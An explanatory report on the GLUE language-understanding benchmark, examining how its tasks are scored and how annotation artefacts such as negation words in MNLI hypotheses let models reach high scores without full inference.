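# Do GLUE scores measure language ability or dataset artefacts?

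## What GLUE tests and what its scores were taken to show

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a collection of nine English tasks that researchers use to test how well a computer system handles written language. A group from New York University, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind released it in 2018. Each task consists of short texts with correct answers. For example, one task is to classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and another is to determine whether two questions mean the same thing. A system's GLUE score is the average of its scores on the nine tasks. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict words, and for some years their GLUE scores were the standard evidence that they understood language.

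In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) complained that most earlier systems handled a single task and did badly on texts from other sources. They wanted understanding "beyond the detection of superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs". They reasoned that a system could do well on many tasks, some with little training data, only if it shared linguistic knowledge among them. They used existing datasets rather than building any from scratch, on the grounds that the field had already implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. This gave the benchmark immediate credibility, but GLUE also inherited any quirks in the nine datasets.

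### The nine tasks

Four of the tasks are natural language inference (NLI) tasks. The system reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether it makes another sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, reprints a typical item from MNLI, the largest of the four. The premise is a transcript of someone from Saint Louis saying that the Cardinals mostly lost. The hypothesis is "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won", and the label is contradiction. The other three inference tasks have only two labels, entailment and not entailment.

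The counts and examples in the table come from the GLUE dataset card on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

| Task and question | Source of the texts | Training / test items | Example and label | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | Books and articles on linguistic theory | 8,551 / 1,063 | "Our friends won't buy this analysis, let alone the next one we propose." Acceptable | Matthews correlation |
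| SST-2: is the sentence positive or negative? | Film reviews | 67,349 / 1,821 | "hide new secretions from the parental units" Negative | Accuracy |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | Online news | 3,668 / 1,725 | Two orderings of a sentence in which a man named Amrozi accuses his brother of distorting evidence. Equivalent | Accuracy and F1 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | The question site Quora | 363,846 / 390,965 | "How is the life of a math student?" and a question about preparing for an exam. Not duplicate | Accuracy and F1 |
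| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | Headlines, captions, NLI data | 5,749 / 1,379 | "A plane is taking off." / "An air plane is taking off." 5 out of 5 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI: entailment, contradiction or neutral? | Ten sources, among them speech, fiction and government reports | 392,702 / 19,643 | "Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography." / "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work." Neutral | Accuracy on two test sets |
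| QNLI: does the sentence answer the question? | Wikipedia | 104,743 / 5,463 | "When did the third Digimon series begin?" and a sentence about the series' darker tone. Not entailment | Accuracy |
| RTE: entailment or not? | News and Wikipedia | 2,490 / 3,000 | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." / "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." Not entailment | Accuracy |
| WNLI: entailment or not? | Fiction | 635 / 146 | A pin goes through a carrot. "When I pulled the pin out, it had a hole." / "The carrot had a hole." Entailment | Accuracy |

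MNLI has two test sets to show whether a system can handle a change of genre. The "matched" items come from the same genres as the training data, and the "mismatched" items come from other genres.

QNLI and WNLI were adapted from existing datasets. For QNLI, Wang and colleagues took questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and paired each question with single sentences from its paragraph. To stop shared vocabulary from giving the answer away, they chose pairs in which the sentence most similar to the question was often the wrong one. WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each candidate, and the system must decide whether the original sentence entails the result. Some hypotheses appear in both the training data and the development set (the practice items with public labels), but with opposite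 labels, so a system that memorises the training data gets those practice items wrong. Two of the GLUE team's own baselines scored 9.9 per cent on the development set, although each item has only two possible answers.

### How a system takes the test

Most of the systems that made GLUE famous are encoders. An encoder turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a small classifier predicts the answer from them. The standard example is Google's BERT, which is trained in two stages (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). In pretraining, the model processes about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The procedure picks 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hides most of those, and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides. The model also learns to judge whether one passage really followed another in the source. Neither task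 needs human labelling.

Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on one task's labelled examples. For MNLI, the model receives the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence with a separator between them. It produces an output vector C for a marker at the front of the sequence, with 1,024 entries in the larger version of BERT. A new matrix W, with one row per label, turns C into probabilities by the formula softmax(CWᵀ). MNLI has three labels, so W holds 3,072 numbers, compared with about 340 million in the model itself. Fine-tuning adjusts all of these numbers. Devlin and colleagues fine-tune the same pretrained model separately for each task, so "BERT's GLUE score" is the combined score of several models.

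Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, who introduced CoLA in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), found that 300 examples were enough for much of what their models learned from it. They concluded that the training mostly taught the models to use grammatical knowledge that the encoders already had. In *Human vs. Muppet*, however, Nangia and Bowman (2019) found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.7 to 61.8 per cent when they fine-tuned it on 500 examples instead of 393,000. We can't tell from the score alone whether the remaining examples, which added about 25 points, taught BERT something about inference or something specific to MNLI.

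Developers do not see the correct answers to the test items. They run their system on the items and upload its answers to the GLUE website, which scores them and ranks the systems on a public leaderboard. The site allows each user two submissions a day, to keep people from fitting their systems to the test by trial and error. For CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI, the GLUE team got the correct answers privately from the people who held them.

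These precautions guard against peeking at the test answers. But the training and test items usually come from the same process, so they can share quirks that the precautions don't address. A system that learns such a quirk in training can use it to score points on the test without breaking any rules.

### From nine scores to one

Accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other. In QQP 63 per cent of the pairs are not duplicates, so a system could reach about that accuracy by always answering "not duplicate". For the two paraphrase tasks GLUE therefore adds F1, which combines precision (how many of the system's "duplicate" answers are right) with recall (how many of the real duplicates it finds):

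F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CoLA uses the Matthews correlation. With TP and TN for the true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN for the false ones, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for uninformed guessing and −1 when every answer is wrong. In STS-B, systems give ratings, so the score is the correlation between their ratings and the human ones, in both value (Pearson) and rank order (Spearman). GLUE multiplies all of these by 100.

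The GLUE team's best baseline shows how the average works. It was a recurrent network, an older design than BERT's, which they trained on all nine tasks together on top of pretrained word representations called ELMo. It scored 33.6 on CoLA, 90.4 on SST-2, 79.8 on QNLI, 58.9 on RTE and 65.1 on WNLI. The other four tasks have two figures each, and these have to be averaged first: MRPC's 78.0 and 84.4 make 81.2, QQP's 84.3 and 63.1 make 73.7, STS-B's 74.2 and 72.3 make 73.25, and MNLI's 74.1 and 74.5 make 74.3. Every task then counts equally:

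(33.6 + 90.4 + 81.2 + 73.7 + 73.25 + 74.3 + 79.8 + 58.9 + 65.1) / 9 = 70.0

The overall score combines task scores that are not directly comparable. Guessing scores 0 on CoLA but about 50 on SST-2, which has two balanced classes. On WNLI, none of the baselines beat always choosing the more common label, so Wang and colleagues replaced their scores with the 65.1 that this strategy earns. That 65.1 contributed 7.2 of the model's 70.0 points.

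Another GLUE baseline shows how well a system can score without using word order. It represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same representation. It scored 0.0 on CoLA, as one would expect, but 80.0 on SST-2 and 72.1 on QNLI. Its overall score was 58.9, 11 points behind the best baseline, and CoLA alone accounts for a third of that gap.

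### The diagnostic set

Wang and colleagues supplemented GLUE's nine tasks with a diagnostic set of 1,100 NLI examples, which serves as a check on the benchmark and does not count towards the average. They took natural sentences from news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers, edited them slightly to make pairs, and tagged each pair with the linguistic phenomena that decide its label. The tags cover word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse is not true, although the sentences differ by only two words. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the edits small so that a system would have little to rely on except the meaning.

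The team also checked whether the hypotheses alone gave away the labels. Other researchers had recently shown that a classifier could often guess NLI labels without seeing the premise. Wang and colleagues trained two such classifiers, one on MNLI and one on a similar dataset called SNLI, and ran them on the diagnostic examples. They got 32.7 and 36.4 per cent right, close to the 33 per cent expected from random guessing and below the 42 per cent they would have got by always answering "entailment". This rules out only cues that carry over from SNLI and MNLI, but those are the main concern because systems answer the diagnostic questions with the classifier they trained on MNLI.

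The diagnostic set is scored with R3, which extends the Matthews correlation to three labels. The best baseline scored 28, while six language-processing researchers who labelled a sample of 100 examples averaged 80. That baseline had a GLUE score of 66.5, and the system at the top of the main table, with 70.0, scored only 22 on the diagnostic set. The higher average did not go with better handling of the phenomena that the designers had picked out as important.

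The detailed results are more informative than the total scores. Most baselines did fairly well on sentences with universal quantifiers, where Wang and colleagues noticed that a word such as "all" is often enough to get the right answer. They did badly where the usual direction of inference is reversed. For example, "I have a pet squirrel" entails "I have a pet", but "I have no pet squirrels" does not entail "I have no pets". The models with attention, a mechanism that compares the words of the two sentences, tended to treat a dropped word as a sign of entailment in both cases.

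Wang and colleagues offered the set as a tool for analysing errors and comparing models, and did not expect scores on it to reflect performance in applications. Their caution is fair, since the examples are hand-picked and no one knows how often such sentences turn up in ordinary use. But a system that understood the sentences should do better on them than these models did.

### How quickly the scores rose

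In October 2018 BERT raised the GLUE score to 80.5, from 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT. Devlin and colleagues also give BERT an average of 82.1 that excludes WNLI, a task they considered problematic. By 24 May 2019 a variant of BERT had reached 83.9. Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance at 87.1, based on majority votes among briefly trained crowdworkers, and wrote that BERT seemed "genuinely close to human performance". By early July a model called XLNet had passed the human score with 88.4, and *RoBERTa* (2019), which describes a more carefully trained BERT, reported 88.5 the same month.

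Much of the rise came from tasks on which early models had done poorly. RoBERTa scored 88.2 on RTE, where the best GLUE baseline had scored 58.9, and 67.8 on CoLA, up from 33.6. These are large gains on held-out items, and tricks probably do not explain all of them. But some of the progress came more from the format of a task than from its content. On QNLI, leading submissions compared the candidate sentences for a question with one another and marked one as the answer, which is easier than judging each question and sentence separately, as the task describes.

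Scores on the diagnostic set rose more slowly. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported a model score of 42 in mid-2019, with models still at or below chance on some phenomena. The human score of 80 came from experts, whereas the 87.1 on the main tasks came from crowdworkers. But crowdworkers scored 77 when the SuperGLUE team gave them a version of the diagnostic test with two labels, so the sentences are manageable for ordinary readers too. The same generation of models that beat people on the average was therefore still far behind them on the examples written to be hard to answer from surface features.

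Several of the same people built SuperGLUE to replace GLUE. It has eight tasks, with longer texts and more varied formats, and it keeps RTE and a version of the Winograd puzzles. The team collected about 30 proposals, tested the eligible ones on BERT and human annotators, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without training. A strengthened BERT scored 71.5 on SuperGLUE, against an estimated 89.8 for humans. The team expected the gap to be challenging to close, but T5 had nearly closed it five months after SuperGLUE appeared.

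The team's published criteria for choosing tasks cover substance, difficulty, automatic scoring, public data, format and licence, but not features that give the label away. SuperGLUE was created because models scored too high on GLUE, but it did not explain why they did. Researchers still routinely use GLUE to evaluate new methods. For example, *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on five of its tasks.

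### The inference from score to ability

People who cited a high GLUE score as evidence of language understanding rarely spelled the argument out. It needs at least four premises:

1. The labels are right, and giving the right label takes the skill that the task is meant to test.
2. The model that scored well used that skill.
3. The skill holds up on other data.
4. The skills together amount to a general ability to understand language.

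For the RTE item about Iraq, the first premise holds if "not entailment" is the correct label and a system has to compare the two headlines to arrive at it. The second fails if the model did not compare them and gave its answer because one begins with "No". Even if the model did compare them, it might still fail on contracts or text messages, which would cast doubt on the third premise. Someone could accept the first three premises for all nine tasks and still reject the fourth, on the ground that labelling a sentence or two at a time is too small a part of understanding.

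Refuting a premise makes the argument unsound, but it does not prove the opposite conclusion. A model might have a skill and still get many of its points in some other way.

This report distinguishes artefacts from shortcuts. Both involve surface cues, which are features that one can read off a text without understanding it, such as its length or the presence of a particular word. An artefact is a link between a surface cue and the label in a dataset, caused by how people made the data. A model takes a shortcut when it has learned a rule that relies on a surface cue in place of the intended skill. Suppose nine in ten of the training items containing "no" had the label "not entailment" because of some habit of the people who wrote them. That would be an artefact, and anyone could establish it by counting. Establishing whether a particular model answers "not entailment" because an item contains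 "no", which would be a shortcut, requires testing the model.

A dataset may contain artefacts that a good model does not need, so finding one casts doubt on the test but leaves open whether the model has the ability being tested. A model can also apply a shortcut to data where the cue no longer matches the label. The baselines that predicted entailment when a word was dropped did this on the diagnostic set, where the rule gave wrong answers.

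## Labels that can be predicted from half of the item

The simplest way to look for artefacts in a task with two sentences is to hide one of them. Whether a premise entails a hypothesis depends on both, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing. To build this kind of test, called a partial-input baseline, researchers remove one part of every item, train a new classifier from scratch on what remains, and measure its accuracy on test items cut down in the same way. Accuracy well above chance means that the remaining part contains information about the label. In MNLI, the hypothesis contains a lot of this information because of how people wrote the sentences.

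### Three hypotheses for every premise

MNLI follows the method of an earlier dataset, SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs and is not part of GLUE. SNLI's premises are captions of photographs from Flickr. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) describes how workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site received a caption without its photograph and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

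Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, describe the same procedure for MNLI, with 387 workers and more varied premises. They asked workers to write one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation in the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Four other workers then relabelled each development and test item, and the majority label matched the writer's in 92.6 per cent of cases. This is a good check on individual labels, but it can't reveal a pattern across thousands of items, because each worker judges one pair at a time.

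Every premise appears once with each label, so the premise alone is almost no help in predicting the label. The hypotheses are not balanced in this way. Someone who has to write hundreds of them will find quick methods, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The examples here come from a poster by Gururangan and colleagues, with the premises shortened.

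| Label | Habit | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Negate something | An older man in a red cap paints the Golden Gate Bridge | "Nobody wears a cap." |
| Contradiction | Turn dogs into cats | Three dogs race on a track | "Three cats race on a track." |
| Neutral | Add a reason or purpose | Excited athletes huddle together | "They are huddled together because they are working together." |
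| Neutral | Add a detail | A man works under a train's engine | "A man is doing work on a black Amtrack train." |
| Entailment | Use a more general word | Men and boys play frisbee on grass | "People play frisbee outdoors." |

All of these are correct answers to what the workers were asked. But when many workers write contradictions by negating the premise, a negation word predicts contradiction whatever the premise is. Length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, because workers added information, while 60 per cent of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

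Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example in the SNLI instructions encouraged some of this. The example contains "animals" and "outdoors", which are among the words most typical of entailment, and its neutral sentence adds a purpose. Later work with language models supports the idea that the task encourages these habits. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI instructions to three models and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A BERT classifier that received only the hypotheses reached 86 to 96 per cent accuracy on the models' sentences, compared with 72 per cent on the human ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. The cues also overlapped with the human ones. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored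 88 per cent on GPT-4's, higher than it scored on human-written ones.

### Measuring how much a word gives away

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Here p(word, label) is the proportion of all hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as they would if they were unrelated, positive if they do so more often, and negative if they do so less often.

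Real counts from MNLI make a convenient example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided a training set of 206,175 MNLI items according to whether they contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the size of each group:

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Total |
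|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 | 14,671 |
| Without one | 57,498 | 67,376 | 66,630 | 191,504 |
| Total | 68,656 | 68,897 | 68,622 | 206,175 |

Of the items that contain any of the four negation words, 76 per cent are contradictions, compared with 33 per cent of all items. Negation and contradiction occur together in 11,158 / 206,175 = 0.0541 of the items. Negation occurs in 0.0712 of them and contradiction in 0.3330, so if the two were unrelated we would expect 0.0712 × 0.3330 = 0.0237. The ratio of the observed to the expected proportion is 2.28, and its base-2 logarithm, the PMI, is 1.19. For entailment the ratio is 0.31 and the PMI −1.69, and for neutral they are 0.41 and −1.29.

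Raw PMI is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, gets a PMI of about 1.58, higher than the negation words, although five cases are little evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The rare word's counts become 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to about 0.05, while the PMI of the negation words barely changes.

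The words at the top of each label's list fit the habits. For entailment they include "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", along with vague quantities such as "some" and "at least". For neutral they include "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". For contradiction they include negation words, but also "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

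No single cue predicts the label well, however. Suppose a program answers "contradiction" whenever one of the four negation words is present and "entailment" otherwise. It would be right on 38.1 per cent of the items in the table, less than five points better than always answering "entailment". A classifier that does much better must combine many weak cues.

### How well the hypothesis alone predicts the label

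Gururangan and colleagues trained such a classifier with fastText, a standard tool that represents a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Given only the hypothesis, it was right on 67.0 per cent of SNLI's test items, compared with 34.3 per cent for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9 per cent on the matched set and 52.3 on the mismatched set, where guessing the most common label would score 35.4 and 35.2. The cues are weaker in MNLI than in SNLI, but they predict labels almost as well in genres absent from the training data.

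The result does not depend on the choice of classifier. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got 63.3 per cent on SNLI with Naive Bayes, a simple method that multiplies together how typical each word is of a label. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, fine-tuned a large version of T5 on MNLI hypotheses and got 61.7 per cent.

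Gururangan and colleagues concluded that artefacts are enough to classify more than half of MNLI and two thirds of SNLI correctly. These figures describe the scores accurately but overstate the problem, because a classifier also gets a third of its guesses right. If it identifies the label from the hypothesis for a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/3. An accuracy of 53.9 per cent on MNLI then gives a k of about 31 per cent, and 67.0 per cent on SNLI gives about 50 per cent. This model is crude, because real cues usually make a label more likely without determining it, but k still seems a better guide than raw accuracy to how many MNLI labels a simple classifier can get from the hypothesis alone.

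*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) helps show whether artefacts of this size are normal for NLI data. It reports the accuracy of a recurrent network trained on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. People wrote the hypotheses in two of the datasets and only judged pairs from other sources in five. The other three were converted automatically from datasets for other tasks. The table gives accuracy on test items, or on the matched development set for MNLI.

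| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Commonest label | Hypothesis only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by workers | 34.3 | 69.0 | 34.7 |
| MNLI | Written by workers | 35.5 | 55.5 | 20.1 |
| SciTail | Judged by workers | 60.0 | 66.6 | 6.5 |
| JOCI | Judged by workers | 57.3 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| SICK | Judged by workers | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | Judged by workers | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
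| ADD-1 | Judged by workers | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| SPR | Converted | 65.4 | 86.6 | 21.1 |
| FN+ | Converted | 57.5 | 61.1 | 3.6 |
| DPR | Converted | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The baseline beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The results on SNLI and MNLI stand out, which suggests that asking people to write a sentence for a given label is a large part of the problem. Tsuchiya drew a similar conclusion from SICK, where his classifier gained nothing. SICK's sentences also describe everyday scenes but come from hand-written rules. But SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, compared with SNLI's 549,367, and more than half of SICK's are neutral. The classifier answered "neutral" on all but eight of the 4,927 test items, and with so little training data it might have missed cues that exist.

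SPR is the exception among the converted datasets. Its hypotheses state properties of the things in a sentence, for example that some experts were sentient or that a campaign was. A reader can judge both without the premise, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues regard this as different from a statistical quirk, since it draws on real knowledge of the world. In FN+, by contrast, the clue was bad grammar. An automatic procedure had swapped words, and the swaps that changed the meaning often produced ungrammatical sentences. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly marked as not entailed, only 20 per cent were grammatical, against 88 per cent of 50 that it correctly marked as entailed. Researchers therefore need to examine the data before they attribute a high partial-input score to an artefact. In SNLI and MNLI, they found that the clues included the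 words "nobody", "sleeping" and "because", which hardly reflect knowledge of the world.

### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues also tested how the cues affect the scores of full models, which receive both sentences. They labelled each test item "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it got it wrong. They then trained three leading NLI models of the time on the ordinary training data and scored them on each group.

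| Model | SNLI: all / easy / hard | MNLI matched: all / easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 / 92.4 / 69.4 | 72.0 / 85.3 / 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 / 92.6 / 71.3 | 74.1 / 86.2 / 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 / 93.4 / 72.7 | 77.0 / 87.6 / 64.1 |

The best of them, DIIN, got 77.0 per cent of the matched MNLI items right overall, with 87.6 per cent on the easy ones and 64.1 per cent on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues took these gaps as a sign that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts" and that earlier work had overestimated their ability.

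The second claim is better supported than the first. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard items by definition, so a model that behaved like it would score close to zero on them too. DIIN's 64.1 must therefore come largely from using the premise. The score is not a pure measure of inference ability, however, because many hard items contain a cue that points to the wrong label, such as an entailed hypothesis with "no" in it. A model that combines the premise and hypothesis according to how well each predicted the label in training will be biased toward the wrong label on these items.

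For the same reason, deleting the easy items does not produce a clean dataset. If we removed the 11,158 contradictions with a negation word from the MNLI counts above, none of the remaining 3,513 items with such a word would be a contradiction. A classifier could then learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues point out this problem and suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead.

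The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on hard items shrank with the next generation of models. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that the smaller version of BERT scored 84.9 per cent on the mismatched MNLI development items and 76.7 on the hard mismatched test items. DIIN scored 76.5 on the full mismatched test set and 64.4 on its hard items. BERT was about 8 points better overall and 12 points better on the hard items. If BERT's gains had come from picking up more cues in the hypothesis, we would expect a larger improvement overall than on the hard items.

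### Whether full models ignore the premise

A strong hypothesis-only baseline casts doubt on the first assumption in inferring ability from scores, that a model needs the intended skill to give the right label. Many MNLI items can be labelled correctly without that skill. The baseline doesn't establish whether a particular model given both sentences skips comparing them, because the baseline is a different model with different training.

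One approach is to train a model on whole items and then test it with useless premises. Tsuchiya trained two recurrent networks on SNLI, then replaced every word in the test premises with a symbol for an unknown word. The networks still scored 66.0 and 56.7 per cent on the items that were easy for his hypothesis-only classifier, though the most common label made up only 36.6 per cent of those items. They scored about 34 per cent on the hard items. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) did something similar with RoBERTa and found a gap of 23.3 points between easy and hard items when the premises were uninformative. So these models had learned the cues. But Elazar and colleagues object that a model may behave oddly on input unlike its training data. A model may also rely on the hypothesis when it has nothing else and still use the premise when there is one.

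Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, make the argument with a thought experiment in which someone learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. If the teacher removes the context, the learner has to use the giveaways, but the same learner might learn the task properly if the context is left in.

To test this on RoBERTa, they selected SNLI items that either a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model labelled correctly. They then edited each premise so that a different label became right, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts its original premise, in which a girl walks an ox through a green field. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her across the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that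 relied only on the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

RoBERTa labelled an average of 73 per cent of the 300 edited items correctly, with 50 items for each possible change of label. It got 90 per cent right when a contradiction became an entailment, and 76 to 78 per cent for four of the other changes. The word-counting model scored only 16 per cent with access to both sentences, so the edits had not just replaced one obvious cue with another.

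RoBERTa did much worse on the remaining change, from neutral to entailment, getting 42 per cent right. One would expect a hypothesis cue to mislead the model here, since neutral hypotheses tend to contain an added purpose or detail, which remains after the edit. Fifty items and one model are not enough to be sure. But the title's "they don't" is stronger than the result, and Srikanth and Rudinger write that the model overcomes the artefacts "in many, but not all, cases". They describe partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs", which seems right.

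Elazar and colleagues found less favourable results on MNLI. They took items that a fine-tuned model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from another, randomly chosen item. The two sentences are then unrelated, so the answer should change to neutral. For instance, "The other men were shuffled around" might now follow "The dog barked". They checked 50 of the swapped MNLI pairs by hand, and the old label was wrong for all of them. Yet across twelve models, the share of answers that changed ranged from 46.9 to 81.8 per cent. On RTE, which has weaker hypothesis cues, the models changed their answer at least 97 per cent of the time.

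These findings are compatible. A model might use the premise when it is relevant and otherwise rely on the wording of the hypothesis. It would then do fairly well with Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises, which bear directly on the hypothesis, and badly with random premises, which give no evidence for or against it. This is only one possible explanation, because the datasets also differ.

Elazar and colleagues also tried to correct the fault by adding pairs with swapped premises, labelled neutral, to the MNLI training data and fine-tuning T5 again. The share of changed answers rose from 71.5 to 99.7 per cent, while accuracy on the ordinary development items stayed at 89.3 per cent. The MNLI scores therefore did not reveal the large difference in how the two versions of the model treat an irrelevant premise. However, a model that only looks for shared words would also pass the swap test,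 because randomly paired sentences share few words.

The negation groups provide further evidence that full models use the cues. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and scored it separately on the six combinations of label and negation. It averaged 82.5 per cent but scored only 65.7 on its worst group. Harder items in that group can't fully explain the gap, because a training method that concentrates on whichever group is doing worst, combined with stopping the training early, raised the lowest score to 77.7. The average fell by only about a point, to 81.4.

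Researchers now commonly distinguish whether a dataset contains a cue from whether models follow it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies AI judges that trace the errors of AI agents, treats a successful partial-input baseline as evidence that a cue exists and tests separately whether the judges follow it.

### What a low baseline score leaves open

A dataset can still contain artefacts when a hypothesis-only classifier fails on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed datasets to show why.

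The first dataset built by Feng and colleagues is deliberately absurd. They copy each SNLI item three times, give each copy a different label, and replace its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance because every hypothesis appears equally often with each label. A model given both sentences labels every item correctly by copying the label from the premise. A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so Feng and colleagues built a second dataset that defeats both baselines.

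They add one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The label depends on the combination:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

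Each row and each column contains every label once. Knowing only that the premise has an A leaves three equally likely labels, as does knowing only that the hypothesis has a B. A premise with an A and a hypothesis with a B always mean entailment. In the most extreme version, the nine combinations are the entire dataset. A model given either sentence alone then scores at chance, and a model given both can score 100 per cent by memorising nine pairs, without understanding any language.

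Real datasets don't contain code words, but Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI. They gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis and one word of the premise, its last noun. Accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent, which amounts to solving 15 per cent of the items that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of these the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". A person would not see a contradiction there. In the training data, however, children in captions that end with "camera" are often smiling, which makes the hypothesis that they are crying false. This is arguably a faint kind of knowledge about photographs, but it isn't inference from the premise, and a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect the pattern.

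Dataset builders still make the inference that Feng and colleagues warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 21 and 29 per cent when given only the hypothesis. It concludes that the data is robust against simple artefacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. The claim about simple artefacts is plausible, provided that the models could learn patterns in the dataset from training examples. The claim about reasoning goes too far, because cues that span both sentences would not affect this score. The GLUE team's hypothesis-only check on its diagnostic set has the same limit, because a model could still get answers right by comparing the two sentences superficially, for example by counting shared words.

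## The surface cues in each of the other tasks

MNLI's hypotheses contain cues to their labels because workers wrote one hypothesis for each label. Most of the texts in the other eight tasks come from people who had no label in mind, such as film critics, journalists and Quora users, so each task needs its own search for cues. Wang and colleagues ran a baseline on all of GLUE that is a convenient point of comparison. It averages the word vectors of a sentence, so it ignores word order.

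Such a model can learn that "dull" is a criticism, or that two questions are both about visas, but nothing that depends on how the words fit together. Its score shows how many points a system can get without syntax. It isn't a measure of artefacts, since knowing what "dull" means is part of knowing English.

The table compares its test scores with those of BERT, the crowdworkers hired by Nangia and Bowman, and a system that does not use the text. Where there are two figures, they are accuracy and F1, except for STS-B, where they are the two correlations.

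| Task | Without reading | Word average | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50 | 80.0 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| CoLA | 0 | 0.0 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| MRPC | 66.5 / 79.9 | 73.4 / 81.5 | 85.4 / 89.3 | 80.8 / 86.3 |
| QQP | At least 76 / 0 | 79.1 / 51.4 | 89.3 / 72.1 | 80.4 / 59.5 |
| STS-B | 0 / 0 | 61.2 / 58.7 | 87.6 / 86.5 | 92.7 / 92.6 |
| QNLI | 50 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| RTE | 50 | 54.1 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
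| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 95.9 |

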